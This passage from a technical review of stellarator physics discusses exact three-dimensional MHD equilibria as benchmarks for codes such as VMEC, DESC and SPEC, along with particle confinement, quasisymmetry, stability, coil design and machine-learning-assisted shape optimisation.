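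SPEC avoids the spike by using the stepped pressure of Bruno and Laurence, with a force-free field of constant λ in each layer. The field lines within a layer may form islands or be chaotic. HINT and SIESTA also allow islands, but they don't use stepped pressure. HINT alternates between evening out the pressure along field lines and letting the field relax, with some electrical resistance, towards force balance. SIESTA starts from a VMEC result and makes small resistive changes to the field that let field lines break and rejoin. In both codes an island can open at a rational surface and flatten the pressure, which removes the source of the large current.

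### Why earlier tests could miss errors

Developers have long compared codes with one another. But VMEC, GVEC and DESC all assume nested surfaces, so they could agree on surfaces that the true field doesn't have. If two codes disagree, the comparison alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

A code can also compute the force error left in its solution, but a small force error does not guarantee an accurate field. Near a rational surface, where the divisor mι − n might be 0.002, an error of one part in a million in the driving term becomes an error of one part in 2,000 in the current.

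Axisymmetric formulas give an exact solution to check a code against, and Auburn University's *Simple, general, realistic, robust, analytic tokamak equilibria* lists benchmarks first among their uses. But nothing varies with φ in such a test, so every coefficient with n ≠ 0 is zero, and a code with a wrong sign in a term multiplied by n would still pass.

Expansions about the magnetic axis include the three-dimensional terms, but *Extending near-axis equilibria in DESC* (2026) points out that these expansions are only approximate. A discrepancy could therefore come from the expansion instead of the code. Comparing the code's field with an exact three-dimensional solution, which also includes all of those terms, removes this ambiguity because it gives the code's error at any point.

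### Running a test

Landreman's ι = 2 family is a convenient example, with ε = 1/2 and the plasma ending at δ = 1/64. The tester first has to convert the boundary to the code's coordinates, because Landreman's formulas give x, y and z in terms of field-line labels and a position ζ along the line, while VMEC takes R and Z at given values of φ. For each φ, the tester solves for the matching ζ, then fits Fourier series to the resulting curves. The series need enough terms to keep the fitting error small.

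The code also takes the total toroidal flux and the profiles of pressure and rotational transform as inputs. The flux inside a surface is π√(1−ε²)ψ, so the fraction s of the flux enclosed is ψ/δ, and the pressure falls linearly with s. VMEC's pressure input is in pascals, so it equals the pressure in the formulas divided by μ₀. If the unit of field is 1 tesla, the pressure on the axis is about 24,900 pascals. Landreman gives the averages under VMEC's names for them, volavgB and betatotal.

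| Quantity | Exact value | Role in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Toroidal flux | 0.0425 | Input |
| Pressure | 0.03125(1 − s) | Input |
| Rotational transform | 2 on every surface | Input |
| Radius of the magnetic axis | 0.866 at every φ | Output |
| Height of the magnetic axis | 0.25 sin 2φ | Output |
| Average field strength (volavgB) | 0.944 | Output |
| Average beta (betatotal) | 3.51% | Output |

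A more demanding version supplies the profile of toroidal current instead of the transform, and the code then has to find ι for itself.

After the code runs, the tester compares the computed field with the formula at many points, because averages can hide local errors. The tester then repeats the run at higher resolution. With a second-order difference scheme, doubling the number of surfaces should cut the error to about a quarter. With smooth polynomials and Fourier series, each batch of extra terms should divide the error by a roughly constant factor until rounding error dominates. If the error levels off sooner, the code or its input data contains a mistake or limitation that higher resolution will not fix.

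### Results so far

Landreman published scripts with the September solutions and reports that numerical equilibria match the formulas, but the paper gives no error figures. Sengupta and colleagues published the most informative numbers, using their vacuum fields to test VMEC2000, VMEC++ (a newer rewrite), SPEC and DESC. They gave the codes the outer surface, the toroidal flux, zero pressure and zero toroidal current, and the codes computed the rotational transform, ι. One field had ι = 1/√5 on every surface, and the other was sheared, with ι = √2/7 on the axis.

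VMEC's error in ι fell to a few times 10⁻⁵ away from the axis as radial resolution increased, but next to the axis it stayed between 10⁻³ and 3 × 10⁻³ regardless of resolution. Developers already knew of this weakness, and comparison with the exact fields measured its size. An error of 10⁻³ is small relative to an ι of 0.447, but it would obscure the shear in Landreman's sheared example, where ι changes by only about 0.0009 across the plasma. VMEC2000 did not converge on the sheared field.

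SPEC's error in ι was about 10⁻⁸ for the field with constant transform and 10⁻¹⁰ for the sheared one. DESC's errors were 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻¹¹. However, both codes were given part of the exact solution. SPEC used the exact magnetic axis as the centre of its coordinates, and DESC started from the exact surfaces. The runs therefore show that both codes stay very close to the right answer once they are there, which is easier than finding it from a rough guess. Vacuum fields also suit SPEC particularly well, because they are the λ = 0 case of the fields it uses within each layer. A smooth pressure would be a harder test, because SPEC can only approximate it with more and more steps.

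*Exact analytic anisotropic three-dimensional equilibria with nested magnetic surfaces, confined drift orbits*, which shares several authors with the vacuum-field work, adds a test with pressure. It runs DESC on two sheared equilibria in which the pressure along the field differs from the pressure across it. The runs again started from the exact solution, with the transform left as an output. Raising the highest poloidal mode number from 12 to 14 and the highest toroidal one from 40 to 48 cut the largest relative error in the field from 9.6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. At the lower resolution, a run with the vacuum field alone had the same error, which suggests that the error came mostly from representing the geometry rather than from the extra pressure terms.

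López proposes the cubic-equation vacuum field as a benchmark but does not report running any code on it. The full ring is an awkward shape for VMEC and DESC, which need each flux surface to appear as one closed curve in every vertical slice. López therefore suggests using a much thinner tube around the same axis, the part with Q below 1/100, in suitably rotated coordinates. López suggests GVEC for the other vacuum fields, including the one whose axis appears to be knotted. GVEC's coordinate frame is more flexible and can follow shapes such as a figure of eight.

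### Terms that symmetric tests leave out

The series at the start of this section omit the sine terms in R and the cosine terms in Z, which vanish under stellarator symmetry. For m up to 8 and n from −8 to 8, each surface needs 289 coefficients with the symmetry and 578 without it.

In a symmetric test the additional 289 are all zero. If a programmer mixed up two of them or gave one the wrong sign, testing against Landreman's September solutions would not reveal the mistake. Issan and colleagues give this as the practical reason for breaking the symmetry, and mention VMEC, SPEC and DESC as codes that use the saving. Tests without the symmetry are also needed for VMEC++. Its developers' published description lists configurations without stellarator symmetry among the features still missing from the rewrite.

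Rotating a symmetric plasma about the vertical axis, by 20° for example, is a simpler way to cover part of the gap. The rotation turns some of each cosine with n ≠ 0 into a sine, so the extra terms are no longer zero, and the exact solution is still known. But it does not change the terms with n = 0, so the sines in R and the cosines in Z that describe a lopsided average cross-section remain untested. The October ι = 2 family makes these terms nonzero too, because its cross-sections already lean before the stretch that makes the ring three-dimensional.

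The extra parameter, τ₀, also allows a graded test. At τ₀ = 0, the code should give the same result whether its asymmetric terms are on or off. A tester can then raise τ₀ gradually and see where the error starts to grow. Runs with τ₀ and −τ₀ should give equal volumes and equal beta, which a tester can check before comparing the fields point by point.

The paper reports no runs with equilibrium codes, so its solutions have yet to show whether any code has a fault in these terms.

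### When the code must find the edge

All the tests so far fix the boundary in advance. In an experiment, the coils' field and the plasma's own currents determine where the plasma's edge settles. A free-boundary code takes the external field as input and moves the edge until no field line crosses it and the sum of plasma and magnetic pressure is equal on both sides.

*Verification of the Shafranov shift in free-boundary VMEC, DESC, and SPEC calculations*, published in 2025, used a set of current-carrying filaments that produce rotating elliptical surfaces. Without plasma pressure or currents, the correct field is that of the filaments, so the three codes could be checked against it. With pressure, currents in the plasma add their own field, so the filaments' field alone is no longer the correct solution.

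*Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* supplies an exact reference with pressure. For the mirror-symmetric member of its first family, the field inside the plasma is

B = H∇ζ + ∇Φ,

where Φ is a known function and H = H_a + 2ψ, with H_a its value on the axis. Outside the plasma there must be no current. Replacing H by its constant edge value, H_a + 2δ, leaves only gradients, which have no curl. The resulting field matches the plasma's at the edge, but its divergence is not zero. A correction of the form

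∇[α₂(ψ − δ)² + α₃(ψ − δ)³ + …]

repairs this. It vanishes at the edge, so the match survives, and each coefficient follows from the earlier ones by differentiation.

If the series stops at the tenth power, the field still has no curl and matches exactly at the edge. The remaining divergence is proportional to (ψ − δ)⁹, so halving the distance from the edge reduces it by a factor of about 500. Because every component of the field matches, there is no current sheet on the surface, so the pressure must fall to zero there.

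A tester can give the code the component of the field perpendicular to a control surface just outside the plasma, for instance at ψ = 1.12δ. Alternatively, the tester can calculate the field of the plasma's own current with the Biot–Savart law, subtract it from the total field, and supply the remainder as if coils produced it. In either case, the code should recover the plasma edge at ψ = δ.

The paper plots the outside field only up to ψ = 1.2δ, about 10% beyond the plasma's radius, so a code needs a fairly good initial guess for the edge. The other equilibria in the paper carry a net toroidal current, and matching them requires an additional potential that depends on numerical root finding. This restricts the benchmark to a field with ι = 0, which no stellarator would use. The paper checks the truncated series but does not run a free-boundary code on it.

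### Limits of the tests

None of the exact fields contains a singular current, an island or a chaotic region, so a code could handle all three badly and still reproduce every field. Comparing HINT and SIESTA with the exact solutions can reveal false islands, but it can't show whether the codes calculate the width of a real island correctly.

Shear does not automatically make a test difficult either. In Landreman's worked example, the simplest rational surface has ι = 167/73, and only a ripple with m of at least 73 can resonate there. The DESC runs described above stopped at m = 14, so a run at that resolution would not include the resonance. A stricter test sets ε = 2 and S close to 1.179, which brings ι near the axis to 5/2, where a ripple with m = 4 resonates. The exact current is smooth there too, so any spike in the computed current would be the code's error.

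The families with a constant whole-number transform have the opposite difficulty, because the same low-order ripples resonate on every surface. Real designs avoid this, so a code's failure on these families may be a poor guide to its performance on a practical stellarator.

Instability also complicates tests against the November families. Their energy is not at a minimum, so a code that minimizes energy could in principle move away from the exact solution. The displacement that proves the instability has the same field periods and stellarator symmetry as the equilibrium, so a code's usual symmetry settings would not block it. DESC should be less affected because its force error is zero at any equilibrium, stable or not.

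The exact solutions also cover a narrow range of inputs. In every elementary-function solution with pressure, the pressure is linear in ψ, while designers work with many different profiles. The formulas also determine the shape of the boundary. The available shapes include saddle-shaped rings with ι = 2 and flat ellipses more than twice as long as they are wide, but none approximates Wendelstein 7-X or any other existing machine.

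## What a reactor needs beyond an exact equilibrium

An exact equilibrium guarantees only that the forces on the plasma cancel. Particles may still drift out, a small disturbance may grow, and practical coils may be unable to produce the field. Nobody designed the exact solutions to meet these requirements, and the ι = 2 families fail the two that are easy to test from their formulas.

### Why particles leave perfect surfaces

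Between collisions, a charged particle in a strong magnetic field keeps its energy E and its magnetic moment μ = mv⊥²/(2|B|) nearly constant, where m is its mass and v⊥ its speed at right angles to the field. Its speed along the field is then

v∥ = √(2(E − μ|B|)/m).

A particle's speed along the field falls as it moves into a stronger field. The speed reaches zero where |B| = E/μ, and the particle turns back. A particle with little motion along the field therefore bounces back and forth in a dip in the field strength, and physicists call it trapped.

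The twist of the field lines cancels the vertical drift only for particles that follow a line all the way around, and trapped particles don't. This does little harm in a tokamak, where the field is weakest on the outer side of the ring. Trapped particles there bounce between points above and below the midplane, and their drift across the surfaces averages to zero over each bounce. In a stellarator, the coils add a ripple of shorter dips to the field strength along each line. A particle caught in one of these dips stays at almost the same poloidal angle, so it keeps drifting in the same direction and can eventually leave the plasma, even though every field line stays on its surface.

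Collisions help by knocking particles out of the dips, but they become rare in a hot plasma. As Beidler, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Demonstration of reduced neoclassical energy transport in Wendelstein 7-X*, the resulting energy loss grows as the temperature to the power 9/2, compared with 1/2 for the corresponding loss in a tokamak. At a fixed density, doubling the temperature multiplies this loss by about 23 and the tokamak loss by 1.4. The problem is also serious for the fast helium nuclei, or alpha particles, that fusion produces, because they have to stay in the plasma long enough to heat it.

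The net drift follows from a third quantity, the second adiabatic invariant

J = ∫ m v∥ dℓ,

taken along the field line between the two turning points. A trapped particle keeps J constant as it drifts from line to line. If J is the same on every line of a flux surface, there is no net drift off that surface, a property called omnigenity.

Landreman's ι = 2 family does not have it. On each of its flux surfaces |B|² equals a constant minus R² + 4z², and the field strength dips four times per circuit. Near the magnetic axis, the formulas for the field lines give the lowest value of |B|² in one of these dips as approximately

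1 − ε² + 2ε(u + ε/2) − 2√(1−ε²) v,

where u and v label the line. Around a flux surface, this minimum varies between 1 − ε² − 2√ψ and 1 − ε² + 2√ψ. For ε = 1/2 and ψ = 0.0001, the lowest field strength ranges from 0.854 on one line to 0.877 on another. A particle at the bottom of the dip can move only between lines with the same minimum. In the plane of labels, such lines form an almost straight path while the flux surfaces are circles, so the particle drifts from one surface to the next.

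### Quasisymmetry and the quasi-isodynamic property

Omnigenity constrains the strength of the field, not its direction, so a strongly asymmetric device can still come close to it. Its strictest version, quasisymmetry, is defined in Boozer coordinates, a choice of poloidal angle θ and toroidal angle φ in which a particle's drift motion depends on its position within a surface only through |B|. The field is quasisymmetric if, on every surface, |B| depends on the two angles only through Mθ − Nφ, where M and N are whole numbers. The contours of |B| are then parallel straight lines when the surface is unrolled into a rectangle. A drifting particle in such a field has a conserved momentum, as in an axisymmetric machine, and stays close to its surface.

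The symmetry is called quasi-axisymmetry when N = 0 and quasi-helical symmetry when both numbers are nonzero. In both cases, |B| must be constant along the magnetic axis, because its variation with θ must vanish there. On the axis, |B| varies by about 15% in Landreman's first worked example and by more than a factor of two in the second, so neither field is quasisymmetric.

That leaves M = 0, or quasi-poloidal symmetry, in which the contours run straight around the torus the short way. *The Geometry of Flux Surfaces with Quasi-Poloidal Symmetry* (2026) reproduces a proof that this is impossible near the magnetic axis. It also argues that this has limited consequences for design, because the proof does not rule out the symmetry farther from the axis.

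A quasi-isodynamic (QI) field is less restrictive. It is omnigenous, and its contours of |B| close the short way around, but they may bend. *Constructing precisely quasi-isodynamic magnetic fields* (Goodman, Camacho Mata and colleagues, 2022) gives the main condition that, for any field strength, the two points with that strength on either side of a dip must be the same distance apart, in Boozer coordinates, on every field line of the surface. Trapped particles then circulate the short way around instead of drifting out. A QI field also suppresses the bootstrap current, which a plasma generates when its density and temperature vary, and which can cause instabilities.

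Wendelstein 7-X was an early attempt at such a field. From above, it looks like a pentagon. The field is strongest and curves most at the corners, so most of the particles caught in the ripple stay in the straighter sections, where they drift slowly.

### Whether exact quasisymmetry exists

In 1991, D. A. Garren and A. H. Boozer tried to build a quasisymmetric equilibrium as a series in the distance from the magnetic axis. Each power of the distance adds unknown functions and equations, and they found that the equations eventually outnumber the unknowns. *Weakly Quasisymmetric Near-Axis Solutions to all Orders* (2021) says their work suggests that exact quasisymmetry and force balance are not compatible everywhere in a plasma. This does not prove that such an equilibrium is impossible, because a system with more equations than unknowns can still have a solution if the extra equations happen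 to be consistent with the rest.

Later work identified which conditions conflict. According to *Vacuum magnetic fields with exact quasisymmetry near a flux surface. Part 1* (2020), there is enough freedom to achieve exact quasisymmetry on a single surface. The 2021 paper shows that the equations can be solved at every power if one drops force balance and keeps a weak form of quasisymmetry, but it leaves open whether the series converges. *Solving the problem of overdetermination of quasisymmetric equilbrium solutions by near-axis expansions* (2020) keeps force balance but allows the pressure along the field to differ from the pressure across it, which also seems to remove the conflict. In September 2026, Landreman still listed exact quasisymmetry with ordinary pressure as an open question.

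Numerically computed fields can come very close to exact quasisymmetry. *Magnetic fields with precise quasisymmetry for plasma confinement* (Landreman and Paul, 2021) presents a vacuum field with two field periods that is nearly quasi-axisymmetric throughout its volume, and a quasi-helical field with four periods. At an average strength of 1 tesla, the components of the first field that break the symmetry are at most about 50 microtesla, comparable to the Earth's magnetic field. To test confinement, Landreman and Paul scaled the fields to reactor size and followed 5,000 alpha particles that started halfway out from the axis for 0.2 seconds. The quasi-helical field lost none of the particles and the quasi-axisymmetric field lost a few, while many earlier designs lost about a quarter.

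### Closed drift paths with direction-dependent pressure

A particle can also stay confined after leaving its flux surface, as long as its drift path closes before it reaches the wall. In November 2026, *Exact analytic anisotropic three-dimensional equilibria with nested magnetic surfaces, confined drift orbits* gave exact equilibria with plasma pressure in which some trapped particles follow such paths.

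The construction starts from a vacuum field B₀ of the kind Sengupta and colleagues had found, and multiplies it by a factor f that is constant on each flux surface:

B = f B₀,  p∥ = P + Q,  p⊥ = P − Q,  Q = (f² − 1)|B₀|²/2.

Here p∥ is the pressure along the field, p⊥ is the pressure across it, and P is a constant. Changing the field strength changes the magnetic forces, and the difference between the two pressures cancels that change exactly. The field lines, flux surfaces and rotational transform stay the same as in the vacuum field.

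For one sheared field, the team calculated J for trapped particles that turn back at 32 field strengths, and each time J had a minimum inside the plasma. Paths of constant J close around such a minimum. The team traced several of these paths for three of the 32 strengths and found that they cross flux surfaces but return. With constant f, the same paths apply to the field with pressure. The calculation uses the average drift instead of following individual orbits, and it covers only particles near the minimum. A different sheared field, which the team used for most of its other tests, had no minimum or maximum of J in any of 36 similar calculations.

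Real plasmas can have direction-dependent pressure, for example when beams of neutral atoms or radio waves heat them. The more serious limitation is that the average of p∥ and p⊥ equals P everywhere. A reactor needs high pressure in the centre and almost none at the edge, but the pressure in these plasmas is nearly as high at the boundary as in the centre. The paper does not construct a vacuum region outside the plasma that could hold it. The solutions also do not resolve Garren and Boozer's problem, because that would require the ratio (p∥ − p⊥)/|B|² to vary along field lines, and here it is constant on each line.

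### Interchange instability

An interchange swaps two neighbouring bundles of field lines together with the plasma on them. If the swap releases energy, the disturbance grows, much as a heavy liquid sinks through a lighter one beneath it. Magnetic shear resists interchanges because neighbouring bundles run at different angles and cannot swap without bending the field. A magnetic well also resists them, because the volume per unit of toroidal flux, dV/dΦ, decreases outwards and plasma that moves outwards has to compress.

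The three families in *Non-axisymmetric MHD equilibria with an arbitrary number of field periods* have neither. Every field line closes after the same circuit time, 2π, so the enclosed volume is 2π times the toroidal flux and dV/dΦ is constant.

To decide whether they are stable, the paper calculates the energy change δW for a particular displacement of the plasma. It starts with a pure interchange, which neither changes the field nor compresses the plasma and therefore costs no energy. It then adds a small motion of size κ within the flux surfaces. The energy change becomes

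δW = ½ ∫ g² [−2κ + κ²(|B|² + γp)] dV,

where g depends on position and γ is the compression constant from VMEC's energy formula. For small κ, the negative term wins. Where |B|² + γp is 1, for instance, κ = 0.1 makes the bracket −0.19. A displacement that lowers the energy exists, so all three families are unstable.

The proof requires closed field lines with a common circuit time and a volume element that is constant along each line. Landreman's ι = 2 family and its October extension by Issan and colleagues have both properties, so they are unstable to the same displacement. Neither paper tests the stability of the sheared families. In Landreman's example, the shear is probably too weak to improve stability much.

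The anisotropic solutions are more stable. In a fluid model with two pressures, no small displacement that leaves the boundary in place can lower their energy as long as p⊥ is less than about 3.79 times p∥. But the usual cause of an interchange is a gradient in the average pressure, and these plasmas have none. Their stability is therefore weak evidence that a plasma with a hot centre and a cool edge would be stable.

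### Transform, current and beta

Wendelstein 7-X has five field periods and a rotational transform close to 1, so a field line makes about a fifth of a poloidal turn in each period. Field lines in the ι = 2 solutions make a whole turn per period. The table compares these solutions with numerically designed fields, including a 2026 design that Han and colleagues found with the help of a machine-learning model.

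| Field | Field periods | ι | Poloidal turns per period | Average beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landreman, ε = 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.5% |
| Issan and colleagues, ε = τ₀ = 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4.5% |
| Landreman and Paul, quasi-axisymmetric | 2 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0 (vacuum) |
| Landreman and Paul, quasi-helical | 4 | 1.24 | 0.31 | 0 (vacuum) |
| Han and colleagues, after optimisation | 4 | 1.39 to 1.52 | 0.35 to 0.38 | 5.1% |

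The high transform of the ι = 2 solutions comes with a large electric current in the plasma. On the magnetic axis of Landreman's field, the current density is 4/(1 − ε²) times the field strength, so stretching the axisymmetric field increases this ratio. With an axis radius of 5 metres, a field unit of 2.5 tesla, ε = 1/2 and the boundary at δ = 1/64, the plasma carries about 2.6 million amperes the long way around the torus. A large tokamak carries as much, and stellarators are meant to avoid such large currents.

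The beta values in the table are similar to those designers aim for, but they show only that the forces can balance at that pressure. An unstable plasma might never reach it.

### Coils and turbulence

An engineer has to produce the field with coils outside the plasma. No finite set of coils can reproduce a plasma boundary perfectly, and many shapes need coils that bend too sharply or sit too close together. According to *Single-Shot Single-Stage Stellarators* (Gil, Fu and Kaptanoglu, 2026), complicated coils and tight tolerances caused most of the cost growth that led to the cancellation of NCSX, an American stellarator. The same problems long delayed Wendelstein 7-X.

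Designers have traditionally optimised the plasma shape first and looked for coils afterwards, but Gil and colleagues do both together. For every shape their program tries, it finds coils within fixed limits on properties such as length, curvature and spacing. One of their designs is comparable to a reactor-sized NCSX at a beta of 4% and uses 18 coils, where the NCSX design needs 78. Another uses a single set of coils for every pressure from vacuum to 4% beta, with only the currents changing, and a reactor has to pass through that whole range when it starts up. None of the exact solutions with pressure has a coil design.

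The equilibrium equations don't describe turbulence. Landreman and Paul expect turbulence to carry more heat out of their precise fields than collisions do, so improving the drift orbits would eventually bring little further benefit. The shape of the field can still reduce some kinds of turbulence. If J decreases outwards, a trapped particle has to gain energy to move outwards while keeping J constant. Goodman and colleagues explain that this energy comes from the disturbance that moves the particle, so the disturbance weakens.

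### How designers find a shape

Stellarator designers start with the properties they want and search for a shape that has them. An equilibrium code computes the field inside a trial boundary. A second program measures the unwanted features of that field as a single score, adjusts the boundary's Fourier coefficients to lower that score, and repeats the calculation.

For their quasi-axisymmetric field, Landreman and Paul minimised

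(error in quasisymmetry) + (A − 6)² + (ῑ − 0.42)²,

where A is the aspect ratio and ῑ the average transform. Without the second term, the program could reduce the error simply by making the ring ever thinner. Without the third, it could return to an axisymmetric field. The search began with a plain circular torus and added finer details of the shape in five steps. The target of 0.42 kept ι away from 2/5, where islands might form, and a final run with SPEC showed no visible islands.

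QI fields are harder to score, because their contours can bend in many ways. Goodman and colleagues take the field strength along a set of lines and build an artificial QI version. Their program flattens extra bumps, stretches every dip to the same depth and height, and adjusts the widths until they match. The score is the difference between the real field and the artificial one, which need not be physically possible. *Optimizing stellarators with hidden symmetry* (2025) instead treats the different kinds of optimised field as versions of one mapping that straightens the contours, and uses it to find a very compact design.

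### Candidate shapes from machine learning

All these searches depend on a good starting shape, and machine learning can supply one. In *Design and Exploration of Ultra-Compact Quasi-Isodynamic Stellarator Configurations*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators, on about 27,600 stellarator boundaries with four field periods. A separate neural network first compressed the 169 numbers that describe each boundary to 43. A user specifies the aspect ratio, the edge transform and two measures of the cross-section, and the model generates matching boundaries. In tests on unseen targets, the average error was about 4%.

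Few of the training shapes were compact, so the team trained the model further on a smaller set built from 409 carefully optimised designs. The model then produced candidates with aspect ratios between 2.7 and 4.9. Two of the three that the team examined in detail lost no alpha particles from the centre in 0.1 seconds, and the third lost 22%. The three had average effective ripples, a measure of heat loss through trapped particles, between 0.31 and 0.68, well above the limit of a few per cent that Beidler and colleagues give for a reactor based on Wendelstein 7-X.

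Han and colleagues started a conventional optimisation from one candidate. The result had a lower effective ripple than Wendelstein 7-X, and in a calculation at 5.1% beta it lost only 0.2% of alpha particles that started halfway out. But it was no longer compact. Its aspect ratio had grown from 4.0 to 10.4 because the score did not penalise a thinner ring. The team has not designed coils for it.

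The diffusion model's proposals can be a few per cent off because an equilibrium code and an optimiser correct them afterwards. In the search for exact solutions, by contrast, a formula must be right in every term, but the equilibrium it describes does not have to confine a plasma well.

### How much the exact solutions matter for fusion

According to Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, the central mathematical question of stellarator theory is whether three-dimensional equilibria with nested pressure surfaces exist. Designers had spent decades optimising fields that nobody could prove existed. López notes that the same proof is missing for vacuum fields, where, according to Sengupta and colleagues, the quality of the surfaces determines how much of the volume confines plasma. Landreman fairly calls it "reassuring" that strong asymmetry does not rule out equilibria with nested surfaces.

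Yet designers had good reasons not to wait for a proof. Wendelstein 7-X began operating in 2015, and Beidler and colleagues showed that it reached plasma conditions that would have been impossible without its optimised field. Landreman and Paul reduced quasisymmetry errors to the size of the Earth's magnetic field, which every real machine must tolerate anyway. Imperfect coils would also spoil an exact equilibrium, so no reactor will contain one.

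For reactor design, the second argument is stronger. Stellarators would still have worked if Grad had been right, and the new proofs cover only particular shapes. A theorem identifying which boundaries allow a smooth equilibrium would be more useful, and so would an exact quasisymmetric field with ordinary pressure and little plasma current.
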